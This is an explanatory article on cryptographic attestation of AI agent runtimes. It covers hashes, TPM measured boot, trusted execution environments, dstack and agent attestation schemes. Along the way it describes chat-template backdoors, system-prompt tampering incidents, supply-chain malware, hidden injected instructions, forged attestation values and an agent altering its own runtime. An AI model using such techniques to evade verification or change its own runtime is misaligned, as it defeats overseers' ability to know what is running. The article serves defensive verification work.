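# Environment hashing for AI agents: how a verifier can check that a model runs in an unaltered runtime

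## What is an AI agent's runtime, and how can it be altered?

Environment hashing lets a remote verifier check which software surrounds an AI model while the model runs. A machine computes a short cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) of that software, trusted hardware signs the hash, and the verifier compares it with the hash expected from approved software. Engineers developed the basic method for computers in general. AI gives it a new use because most people who depend on a model only exchange text with it over a network and never touch the machine that runs it.

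A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. A program has to load the weights, feed them text and act on the output. An *agent* is a model together with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists four capabilities that set agents apart from systems that only answer questions: agents call tools, carry out long sequences of actions without returning to a human between them, delegate work to other agents, and read and write storage that outlasts the session. Each capability needs more software around the model. The *runtime* is everything that executes and surrounds the model: serving code, prompt, tools, settings, operating system, firmware and hardware. Someone who can change part of the runtime can change what the agent does without changing the weights.

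### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a clerk asks a company's accounts agent to check an invoice and pay it. The agent's software first assembles the text the model will process from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, any notes from earlier sessions and the clerk's message. A small script called a chat template joins these pieces with markers that show where each one begins. Someone who edits the system prompt can make the agent pay every invoice from one supplier without checking it.

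An edit to the template can achieve the same thing less visibly. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a backdoor that requires altering only the template, without access to the weights or training data. The model works normally until a trigger appears in the input. In GGUF, a format for distributing models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains, so editing the template changes the file even if the weights stay the same. If the template is stored in a separate file, a check of the weights file misses the edit.

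The assembled text goes to the serving engine, the program that holds the model's weights in memory and runs the model. The engine computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token according to its settings, and repeats. Changing the engine's libraries or settings can alter its answers. Many operators also run a filter, a separate program that blocks forbidden requests before they reach the engine or forbidden replies after they leave it. Removing the filter may take a change to only one line of configuration.

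The model's output may be a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case a payment tool, an amount and an account number. The agent's software, rather than the model, runs the named tool and adds the result to the prompt for another round. If someone has swapped the payment tool for one with the same name that sends the money elsewhere, the company loses its money even though the model's output is correct.

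All of this typically runs inside a container, a package that holds a program together with the libraries it needs. One extra file in the container can start a second program alongside the agent. The operating system controls what each program receives when it opens a file, so a modified one could give the agent an edited system prompt while showing the original to any program that inspects it. On rented machines, a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. It can ordinarily read and overwrite their memory, so it can change the prompt after it has loaded. The processor has built-in software called firmware, which an operator might return to an old version with a known security hole. The graphics chip, which does most of the model's arithmetic, also has firmware and a driver, and an altered driver could substitute a less accurate calculation that needs less computing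 power.

### Changed weights are a separate problem

A provider can also tamper with the model itself, usually to save money, by substituting a smaller one or storing its weights in fewer bits (quantisation). *API-TAIL* (2026) studies providers that answer only a fraction of requests with a cheaper model, a substitution that no customer can detect from a single response. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a 2025 audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models because their output distributions differed from the expected one. Some of those endpoints may have run unaltered weights with different settings, which can also shift the distribution.

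Compressing a model can detectably change the text it produces. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether text could distinguish endpoints that served the same named model at different numerical precision, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The test scored 1.00 on 16-bit and 8-bit versions of one Qwen model, but only 0.67 on 8-bit and 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The endpoints belonged to different providers, so other differences in serving may have contributed to both results.

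Audits of this kind work from outputs alone, and they have to tolerate legitimate differences between runtimes or they will wrongly flag honest providers. *AgentProv* reports that providers' own system prompts cause such false positives in text-based tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* flagged a small change in temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, only 8% of the time, and counts this as a merit because the endpoint was still serving the advertised model. That tolerance is sensible for detecting substituted weights, but it makes the audit a poor fit for detecting an edited prompt or a changed setting, since it is tuned to ignore such changes.

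### Who alters a runtime, and who is harmed

The **operator**, meaning whoever runs the machines, has the easiest access to the runtime. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, and Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review of prompt edits, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. In a similar episode that February, Grok withheld results that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for making an unapproved prompt change, according to Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

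In July, a code update upstream of the bot restored a set of discarded instructions, which left Grok open to echoing extremist posts for 16 hours. Grok praised Hitler and produced antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced this to a few lines, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

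All of these explanations come from xAI, and outsiders could not confirm them. After the May incident, the company began publishing Grok's system prompts, which helps but does not prove what the servers load. Changes outside the prompt can also alter Grok's behavior. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points to April tests in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed.

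Operators alter runtimes by accident, too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of those requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to load balancing.
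- On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips made the engine produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- A change to the code that selects tokens exposed a hidden compiler bug. An approximate routine for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation. The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose because its appearance depended on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on.

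A similar case in spring 2026 involved the software around the model. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March, shipped a bug on 26 March that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added a system prompt instruction on 16 April to keep answers short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says one evaluation later showed a 3% drop from a line in that prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights were unaffected throughout.

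When an operator changes the runtime, the immediate harm falls on users. The model's owner is also harmed if another company runs the model and removes its filters, because the product still carries the owner's name. Auditors are in a worse position than either, because an operator can give them one configuration to test and serve the public another. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) observes that many auditing methods need privileged access to the model's internals, while others depend on providers to report accurately which model they are running. An audit that relies on the operator's report assumes much of what it is meant to verify.

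**An intruder** can plant changes that the operator never sees. In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware exploited the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. Microsoft shut more than 70 of its code repositories after hackers pushed malware into them. Researchers quoted in 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* found that the malware would steal people's credentials when they opened the infected code in an AI coding assistant. The victims were the assistants' users, and the assistants were running their ordinary models.

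An attacker can also alter a runtime through a software supplier, so that the operator installs the alteration believing it to be a normal update. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents, on the public index from which Python developers install packages. The first appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second 33 minutes later, and both were gone within the hour. They added a small file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malicious code ran even in programs that never used the toolkit. It collected passwords and access keys from files and from up to 300 other running processes. The toolkit's genuine core was still in place, so agents went on working as usual, as Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports.

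A developer who read the public source code would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious code was not in the main branch of Microsoft's repository. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) concludes that the attacker may have built the package outside the normal release process and uploaded it directly. The damage may have been modest, since the address that received the stolen data captured at most 50 requests. *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that five days later Microsoft had still not explained how the attacker could publish under its name. *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* (ETN) reports that the source repository was still closed at the end of November.

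There have been similar cases. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) warned in March of two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many different models. The attackers had probably got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. In October attackers poisoned the development kit for Tensorlake, a service that isolates AI agents from the rest of a system. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that Tensorlake's isolation was not breached, but the malware ran outside it, on the machines where developers installed the kit.

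An agent that can write files may be able to alter its own runtime by changing its saved notes, its startup instructions or the code of its tools. It need not intend to do so. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that persistent storage opens a path for instructions hidden in documents and web pages, which an agent might save in one session and follow in the next. The agent may therefore come to differ from the one the user approved.

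Any of these changes can also harm other agents that deal with the altered one. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) simulated agents from separate organisations that deal with one another and identify themselves by cryptographic keys. An agent with a swapped model, a replaced tool or an edited system prompt passed every identity check, because its key and certificate had not changed. Without a check on the configuration, the swapped model did its job unhindered in every trial, while the edited prompt failed in 27% of trials because the model happened to refuse. Once the system compared the running model, tools and prompt with approved ones, it stopped all three attacks every time. This result has a large gap, which the paper acknowledges, because the agent's own host reports what is running and can lie without being detected.

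### Hashes and signatures

Any scheme for verifying a runtime depends on hashes and digital signatures. Nguyen and Husain check the system prompt by its hash and use digital signatures for certificates and log entries.

A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the input is a one-line prompt or a model of several hundred gigabytes. The same input always gives the same output, so two people who hash identical files get identical values. Changing one letter of the prompt changes about half the bits of the hash, and the pattern of changed bits doesn't reveal the edit.

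The hash value works as a fingerprint because it is hard to find other data that shares it. Given an approved file *x*, an attacker needs a different file *y* with *H*(*y*) = *H*(*x*), and blind search would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. The search is easier for an attacker who writes both files, because any matching pair will do. For example, a dishonest supplier might submit a harmless version for approval and keep a harmful version with the same hash. Finding such a pair takes around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which is still infeasible.

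Hashing a list of file hashes produces a single value that changes if any file on the list changes. A mismatch shows that something is different, but not whether the difference is a security fix or a backdoor.

A hash alone doesn't show who reported it, because anyone can copy an approved hash from a web page. A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check that the signature and message belong together. The check fails if even one bit of the message changes, and nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the private key. To show whose key it is, the signer can present a certificate, which is a statement that the public key belongs to a named holder, signed by a party the checker already trusts.

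A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the message, but not that the message is true or recent. An operator could therefore hash the approved prompt, template, tools and container, sign the result, send it to a customer and run something else. A remote party needs further evidence that nobody has altered the runtime answering its requests.

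## Why can an agent not vouch for its own runtime?

Suppose the company in the invoice example rents its accounts agent from an outside operator and asks the operator's machine for a hash of the agent's runtime. On an unaltered machine, a small program reads the prompt, template, tools and container from disk, hashes them and sends the result. If the machine has been altered, the altered software can answer the request with a copy of the approved hash.

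Signing the report doesn't help if the reporting software holds the private key, because an altered version of that software runs in the same place and can use the same key. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) calls this the standard limitation of any self-report, in which "the witness is also the suspect".

A model can't reliably report whether its runtime has been altered. It receives only the text that the runtime assembles, so it can't directly inspect the disk, the graphics driver or its own weights. Someone who edits the system prompt can add an instruction to deny the edit. If the model reports the edit anyway, the serving software can rewrite its reply before sending it. Giving the model a hashing tool wouldn't help, because the agent's software runs the tool and can put any result into the prompt.

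### Measuring each stage before it starts

The remedy is to record a hash of each piece of software before it runs, in a place where the software can't change it afterwards. This hash is called a *measurement*. On servers and PCs, the record usually sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), often a small chip with its own processor and memory. The rest of the machine can reach the TPM only through a fixed set of commands. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, defines these commands in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019). The latest revision dates from March 2026, according to the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page.

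Starting a computer in this way is called *measured boot*, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. When the machine powers on, the processor runs a small, fixed piece of code. No other software is running yet, so nothing can interfere with what this code records.
2. The fixed code hashes the main firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and only then starts the firmware.
3. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the operating system's core.
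4. The kernel can continue with the programs it opens, including the agent's software.
5. When a verifier asks, the TPM signs its record of the measurements. The signed record is a *quote*.

The TPM keeps the record in registers, each the size of one hash. Software can't write a chosen value into a register, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain. It can only ask the TPM to *extend* the register, which means joining the old value to the new measurement and hashing the two together:

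R<sub>new</sub> = *H*(R<sub>old</sub>, measurement)

Apart from adding a measurement, only a restart changes the register, so an altered component can't erase its own measurement. The previous stage sent that measurement to the TPM before the component ran, and once running, the component can add to the register but can't remove anything.

A toy hash function shows the effect. Let *H*(a, b) = (7a + b) mod 97, the remainder after dividing 7a + b by 97, and let the register start at 0. Suppose the approved components have the measurements 12, 30 and 5. The first measurement sets the register to 7 × 0 + 12 = 12. The second gives 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, which leaves a remainder of 17, and the third gives 7 × 17 + 5 = 124, which leaves 27. A verifier who knows the approved software expects the register to end at 27.

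| What the machine loads | Measurements | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Approved software | 12, 30, 5 | 12, 17, **27** |
| Second component altered | 12, 31, 5 | 12, 18, **34** |
| Last two components swapped | 12, 5, 30 | 12, 89, **71** |
| Second altered, last one chosen to compensate | 12, 31, 95 | 12, 18, **27** |

The bottom row shows a successful attack. The altered component leaves the register at 18, and the attacker wants to return it to 27. To do this, the attacker needs a number x such that 7 × 18 + x leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 97. The number 95 works, since 126 + 95 = 221 = 2 × 97 + 27. The attacker then loads a last component whose measurement is 95, or just sends 95 to the register, and the verifier sees the approved value.

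The toy function allows this because anyone can solve the equation or try all 97 possibilities. A real register needs a hash function that resists both, such as SHA-256. No one knows a way to solve SHA-256 for the missing measurement, and trying every possibility is infeasible.

A verifier can't tell much about what went wrong from the final value alone, so the measuring software also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log can be stored on an ordinary disk because the verifier can detect edits by recomputing the register from the log and comparing the result with the value in the quote. If the two match, the verifier can check the entries one at a time. In the toy example, a verifier who receives 34 with the log 12, 31, 5 can confirm that the log is complete and see that the second component changed.

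The TPM specification prevents an attacker from forging a quote by writing a fake one with the approved values and having the TPM sign it as ordinary data. The TPM starts every message about its own state with a fixed marker, and it will not use its *attestation key* to sign outside data that begins with that marker. A verifier also has to check for the marker.

Under measured boot, as the Trusted Computing Group describes it, a machine may enter any state, even an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. Secure Boot, a separate feature, blocks any bootloader that lacks an authorised vendor's signature. However, an attacker can get past it by installing an old bootloader that has a security hole but a valid signature. Vendors can't easily revoke the signing keys, because many machines would no longer start. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation of an open-source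 system for checking remote machines, therefore recommends comparing the bootloader's hash with those of current versions. An old bootloader has a different hash, so the comparison detects it even though its signature is valid.

### What the TPM does not check

Keylime distinguishes a *measuring environment*, which collects the measurements, from a *certifying environment*, which confirms what it received. In an ordinary server, the firmware, bootloader and kernel do the measuring, and the TPM does the certifying. The TPM can't inspect the disk or memory and only receives numbers. If altered firmware sent 30 and 5 but loaded different software, the TPM would sign the resulting 27, and the signature would be valid. The order of measured boot matters because something must measure the firmware before the firmware can send false numbers.

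The TPM doesn't check who sends the numbers, either. Keylime warns that any program on the system can append entries to a log and extend the register to match. This is of little use to an attacker in the boot log, because boot events logged after the boot has finished make no sense. The log of opened files is more exposed. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as programs access them and sends the hashes to the TPM, but a verifier can't tell an attacker's entries from IMA's.

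The attacker still can't remove the entries that IMA made, so if the agent's software opened an unapproved prompt file that IMA was set to measure, that file's hash stays in the log. An entry with the approved prompt's hash is weaker evidence, since another program might have put it there. A verifier should therefore check for entries that don't belong as well as for the expected ones.

The chain can extend from the operating system up to a single application. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), a TPM quote covers everything from the firmware to the system's background programs, including a small measuring program and its libraries. The measuring program then hashes the application's code together with a nonce, a fresh random number from the verifier. The TPM never handles the application's hash in this step, but a verifier can rely on the hash because the quote shows which program computed it. An agent's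 software could take the application's place in such a design.

### Where the chain begins

Nothing measures the fixed code that runs first or checks the TPM's own arithmetic. The Trusted Computing Group calls such components *roots of trust*, which a verifier must trust because it couldn't detect their misbehavior. It lists one each for measuring, storing and reporting. In the toy example, if the fixed code sent 12 after loading something else, every later step could be correct and the result still wouldn't reflect what was loaded.

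A verifier can learn who made a root of trust and how. The TPM's manufacturer issues a certificate for a key unique to the chip, and the computer's manufacturer can issue another to confirm that the chip belongs to that machine. The company renting the accounts agent then has to trust the hardware makers instead of the operator. This is usually better, because a chip maker has little reason to help one operator cheat its customers, but it depends on nobody extracting the keys from the chip.

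In the mid-2000s, researchers built SWATT and Pioneer, which used timing instead of special hardware to detect altered software. The verifier sent a random challenge, and the target machine had to read its own memory in an unpredictable order and return a checksum within a strict time limit. Altered software would need extra steps to hide the alteration, and the verifier would notice the delay. In *Pioneer*, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues used this method to build a detector for hidden kernel malware on an unmodified Intel Pentium processor.

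Checking software by timing its response proved fragile. *Conqueror* reports that other researchers found ways around Pioneer, and that Pioneer's design did not consider attackers who control the hypervisor. According to *ASSURED* (2018), the method is unsuitable over the internet because it needs a direct connection and a checksum routine that nobody can speed up. These schemes also use no secret keys, as *Remote Attestation* (2021) points out, so a faster computer could compute the answer for the altered machine. Work on software-only roots of trust continues, for example in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), but the schemes for cloud machines mostly start from hardware.

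### Trusted execution environments

A conventional measured boot relies on a long chain of firmware, bootloader, kernel and drivers from different suppliers, and a flaw in any one of them can undermine every later measurement. The operator also keeps control of the machine once it has started. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the machine that the processor isolates from everything else, addresses both problems. Even the operator's operating system and hypervisor cannot read or overwrite its memory in the ordinary way.

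When a TEE starts, the processor hashes the code and data that the host has loaded into it, and keeps the hash where the host can't change it. On request, the processor or its built-in firmware signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Because the same hardware computes and signs the hash, a TEE closes the gap that the TPM leaves open. A dishonest host can still load altered software into the TEE, but it can't supply the approved hash to go with it.

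For AI agents, the most practical form is a *confidential virtual machine*, a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, which Intel offers as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Existing agent software can run in one with few changes. However, the processor's launch measurement covers only what is in memory at the start, which may be little more than the virtual machine's firmware. Software that loads later needs its own measurement chain inside the TEE. Intel TDX provides extra registers for this, which use the same extend operation. Like a TPM, the hardware cannot check whether the values sent to these registers are accurate.

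### Virtual TPMs and the cloud provider

Most companies run agents on rented virtual machines, where the TPM is usually virtual too. A virtual TPM is a program, commonly part of the hypervisor, that accepts the same commands as the chip and looks the same to software inside the virtual machine. Whoever controls the hypervisor also controls the virtual TPM's registers and keys and could falsify a quote, so trusting the quote means trusting the cloud provider's conduct and security. On a physical server, a separate controller can load the firmware and anchor the chain in hardware. A virtual machine in a public cloud typically has no equivalent, and Keylime concludes that the virtual machine's user is in effect trusting the provider's entire infrastructure.

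Physical TPMs are certified against the specification, but no such programme exists for virtual ones. Keylime originally used virtual TPMs whose quotes could be traced to a physical chip, but most hypervisors have since dropped that link. A verifier should at least confirm that the virtual TPM belongs to the cloud provider, for instance by fetching its key from the provider, as Google Cloud allows. Otherwise an attacker could run a malicious virtual TPM and substitute its quotes for the real ones.

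If the company renting the accounts agent distrusts the agent's operator but trusts the cloud provider, a virtual TPM may be enough. It does not protect the company if the cloud provider is also the operator, or if someone has broken into the provider's systems.

One solution is to run the virtual TPM inside a TEE. The processor first attests the software in the TEE, including the virtual TPM, which then certifies whatever loads afterwards. The processor's evidence has to cover both the firmware that takes the measurements and the virtual TPM that certifies them, or an attacker could combine an unaltered version of one with an altered version of the other. Unlike a physical TPM, a virtual TPM can also be copied. A malicious hypervisor could clone a virtual machine along with its virtual TPM and mix up the two machines' messages, so each quote has to identify the instance that made it.

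According to Keylime, most cloud providers have traded security for simplicity, so customers have to trust the hypervisor or another proprietary component as well as the processor. It cites OpenHCL, the layer that hosts the virtual TPM in Microsoft's Azure cloud, as an example because OpenHCL's security depends on a feature of Microsoft's own hypervisor.

### How current agent schemes measure up

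The description of an agent attestation scheme should therefore specify what measures the runtime, what signs the result, and why altered software couldn't do either. Several recent schemes hash the right things but leave these points unspecified.

Agent Trust Infrastructure, the system in which Nguyen and Husain stopped every swapped model, replaced tool and edited prompt, takes its measurements in the same process that runs the agent. The testbed is about 1,000 lines of Python that simulate all eight organisations together. It identifies the tool only by its module and function names, so an edit to the function's code that kept both names would probably pass. It doesn't measure program files, containers or the host. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and say that a signature would add nothing in the simulation because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurements. That is true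 of the simulation, but in real use a verifier has to deal with measurements from an untrusted party.

In the accompanying software package, an organisation's certificate authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token, and each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running. The receiving organisation compares the two. This can catch an unauthorised edit on an otherwise sound machine, such as a prompt change that bypassed review, but the sender's host still writes the report, so a compromised host could falsify it. Nguyen and Husain suggest adding a TPM or TEE to strengthen the design, but have not done so. The published attack results come from the testbed, not the package.

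Moloch, a software library for keeping audit records of agents, has a similar but less visible gap. Its attestation record holds hashes of the agent's code, configuration, prompt, tools and runtime, and an authority signs them. The program that creates the record supplies all of the hashes, and the library doesn't check how it obtained them. The record can also include an optional quote from a TEE, but the authority's signature doesn't cover the quote and the library's standard validation doesn't check it. Someone could swap in a quote from an unrelated machine and the record would still pass. Developers who want to rely on the quote would have to add that check themselves.

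An agent can produce a signed record of what it did, on whose authority and with what outcome. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) treats such a record as a self-report until evidence about the underlying platform backs it, because the software that acts also writes the record. One example is an agent with permission to pay a named supplier up to a fixed amount. The draft is an individual proposal from August 2026, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Sokolov asks the group whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea.

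The draft proposes to tie the record and the platform evidence together. If the record only pointed to a TPM quote, an attacker could write a new record with a different outcome and point it to the same quote. If the signed quote also contains a hash of the outcome, a substituted outcome won't match that hash.

Sokolov tried this out on a single workstation with swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. One register held a number standing for the model, and the quote included a hash of the agent's recorded outcome along with a nonce. A simple verifier then handled four cases:

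- It accepted a quote from the unaltered state with a fresh nonce.
- When the experiment put a different number in the model's register, the signature was still valid but the register didn't match the approved value, and the verifier flagged the mismatch.
- It classed an old quote, replayed against a new nonce, as expired.
- It rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine quote.

In a further run described in the draft, the open-source verifier Veraison accepted the good state and rejected both a changed outcome and a quote with one altered byte. But its unmodified TPM component never compared the quote's nonce with the expected one, so a correctly signed old quote could have passed.

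These runs show that the binding's logic works. They can't show that it would hold against a dishonest operator, because swtpm is an ordinary program whose signing key is on a machine the operator controls. The operator could take the key and sign any register values, which is the self-report problem again. Sokolov therefore claims only to have demonstrated feasibility.

A physical TPM would protect the key but would not improve the measurements. The experiment sent the TPM a made-up value instead of the hash of a model file, and a hardware TPM would have accepted it too. The draft makes the same point about outcomes: a quote proves that someone supplied a particular hash, but whether "payment made" is true depends on the software that recorded it. Platform evidence supports that software only if an earlier stage measured the software or its signing key, and the experiment measured neither.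 Proving which model version ran requires measuring the model file, which Sokolov says not every deployment does.

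## What does an environment hash for an agent cover?

An environment hash covers only the components that someone arranged to measure. A confidential virtual machine always measures its initial memory, but the processor has no built-in way to identify a system prompt or a payment tool, so the agent's developer has to decide how to include them in the hash.

MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), which the American research organisation issued as a draft for public review, sorts evidence into three layers: the platform, the application image and the behaviour of the running system. A hash taken at startup describes the platform and the image. For the accounts agent on an Intel TDX machine, the values would typically go to these places:

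| Component | Input to the hash | Usual destination |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's firmware | Initial memory contents | MRTD |
| Virtual hardware and firmware settings | Configuration data | RTMR0 |
| Operating system kernel | Kernel file | RTMR1 |
| Boot parameters | Text of the kernel's command line | RTMR1 or RTMR2 |
| System programs, including the graphics driver | Root of a hash tree over the disk | Boot parameters or kernel file, and so RTMR1 or RTMR2 |
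| Container images with the serving code | Each image | Configuration file, whose hash goes to RTMR3 |
| System prompt, tool definitions, permitted settings | Text or files | Container image, configuration file or a separate RTMR3 entry |
| Weights | File, list of files or hash tree | Separate RTMR3 entry, or data added to the quote |
| Graphics chip's firmware | The chip's own signed report | Data added to the quote |

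The chat template needs its own entry unless it is part of the weights file, as in GGUF.

Settings such as temperature may legitimately vary between requests. A designer can hash the exact value, in which case every adjustment causes a mismatch, or hash a rule that sets the permitted range. The rule helps only if the hash also covers the code that enforces it.

### Registers on Intel and AMD processors

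MRTD is the register that TDX fills before the virtual machine starts. As the hypervisor loads the initial memory, Intel's TDX module hashes the contents in blocks of 256 bytes, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023). The result can't change while the virtual machine exists.

The four registers RTMR0 to RTMR3 each hold a 48-byte SHA-384 value. They start at zero, and software fills them through the extend operation. The firmware normally records configuration data in RTMR0 and the kernel in RTMR1. Published descriptions differ on which register holds the boot parameters and the initrd (a small filesystem that the kernel needs while starting). *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines, places both in RTMR2, while *Intel TDX Demystified* places them in RTMR1. The descriptions can differ because software, rather than the processor, chooses the register. A verifier therefore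 can't interpret RTMR2 without knowing which firmware and bootloader filled it. RTMR3 is free for applications.

AMD's SEV-SNP has a single launch measurement. The AMD Secure Processor, a separate small processor on the same chip, computes this measurement and signs the report with a key derived from fuses set at the factory (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). SEV-SNP has no counterpart to the RTMRs, so a designer can put everything important into the initial image or run a virtual TPM inside the virtual machine to record what loads later.

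### How dstack brings in the application

The open-source system dstack runs ordinary containers in confidential virtual machines. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a design that is meant to stop even an application's own developer from quietly replacing a harmless version with a malicious one. An independent audit by zkSecurity (2025) traced where each measurement goes.

In the version that zkSecurity examined, RTMR1 covers the kernel and initrd, and RTMR2 covers the kernel's command line. The command line contains a hash of the root filesystem, so RTMR2 also indirectly covers every program in the operating system.

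The developer describes the application in a file called `app-compose.json`. It contains the Docker configuration that names the container images, a script to run before the containers start, and the names of the environment variables that the application may receive. At startup, dstack's operating system computes the SHA-256 hash of this file, called the *compose hash*, and extends RTMR3 with it. The operating system requests the keys for the application's disk and network connections only after this step.

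If the accounts agent's system prompt and tool definitions are in the container image or the Docker configuration, the compose hash can cover them. But a configuration often identifies an image by a tag such as `nginx:latest`, and the server storing the image can later attach that tag to different contents. Phala, the company that develops dstack, therefore requires configurations to identify each image by its SHA-256 hash. The compose file also lists the names of environment variables but not their values, so the hash would not cover a system prompt supplied in a variable.

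RTMR3 also receives an application ID, which by default is a shortened hash of the original compose file. The ID stays the same when the developer updates the file, so a verifier who checked the ID but not the compose hash would accept every later version of the agent.

A verifier normally finds the compose hash by recomputing RTMR3 from its log. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026) describes a shortcut that puts the hash in MRCONFIGID, a 48-byte field that the host sets before the virtual machine boots. The Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes this field as immutable storage for a software-defined identifier. By itself, the field contains only a claim by the host, which the verifier distrusts. It is useful because dstack's measured operating system computes the compose hash independently and stops if the two values differ. Lit Protocol, a network that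 manages cryptographic keys, binds its compose file through HOST_DATA, AMD's corresponding launch-time field.

Registers that software can only extend are awkward when many agents share one virtual machine. In Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, a *pod* is a group of containers that run together. If every new pod extended RTMR3, a verifier would need the history of every pod ever started on that machine. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, therefore freeze RTMR3 once the system programs are in place. They put a hash of each pod's identity and configuration in *report data*, a 64-byte field that software fills when it requests a quote. The configuration includes the pod's images, commands and any environment variable values written into it.

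The processor signs the contents of report data without checking them. The pod's hash is therefore only as reliable as the program that computed it, and RTMR3 records that program's configuration and public key. Yang and colleagues contrast their design with Confidential Containers, an established system that gives each pod its own virtual machine. They report that it attests the operating system but does not measure container images because hashing large images would be too slow. A verifier using that system could confirm that a trusted Linux system was running, but not that it was running the accounts agent.

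### The graphics chip gives separate evidence

TDX and SEV-SNP measure what enters the virtual machine's memory. A graphics chip has its own memory and firmware, so the processor's launch measurement can't cover it. NVIDIA's H100 can produce a signed report of its identity, firmware version and support for confidential computing. The graphics driver runs on the main processor, so the operating system's measurements can cover it.

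Valid reports from a processor and a graphics chip don't prove that the two are working together. An operator could run the agent on an approved processor with an altered graphics chip, then forward a report from an approved graphics chip in another machine.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that combines evidence from the processor and the graphics chip. Omega's platform software checks the graphics chip's report and sets up an encrypted connection to that chip. It then adds a hash of the report to the data that AMD's processor signs, along with the user's nonce and a hash of a new public key, so the signature also covers the graphics report. The encrypted connection is essential because the hash alone would show only that software in the virtual machine had the report. The chip must also reject requests that arrive outside the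 connection.

MITRE's draft includes a part on attesting accelerators such as graphics chips, but labels it "informative", which in standards normally means it imposes no requirements.

### Combining the hashes

Given components c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>n</sub>, a designer can hash each one and then hash the results together:

E = *H*(*H*(c<sub>1</sub>), *H*(c<sub>2</sub>), …, *H*(c<sub>n</sub>))

Everyone who computes E must put the components in the same order and turn each one into bytes the same way, or identical runtimes will give different values.

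Different settings can produce the same hash if they are encoded carelessly. Suppose a program joins the accounts agent's payment limit to its maximum number of payments per day and hashes the resulting text. A limit of €500 with 12 payments a day and a limit of €5001 with 2 payments a day both give `50012`, so their hashes match even though SHA-256 is working correctly. Writing the length of each field before its contents prevents this, as does hashing each field separately.

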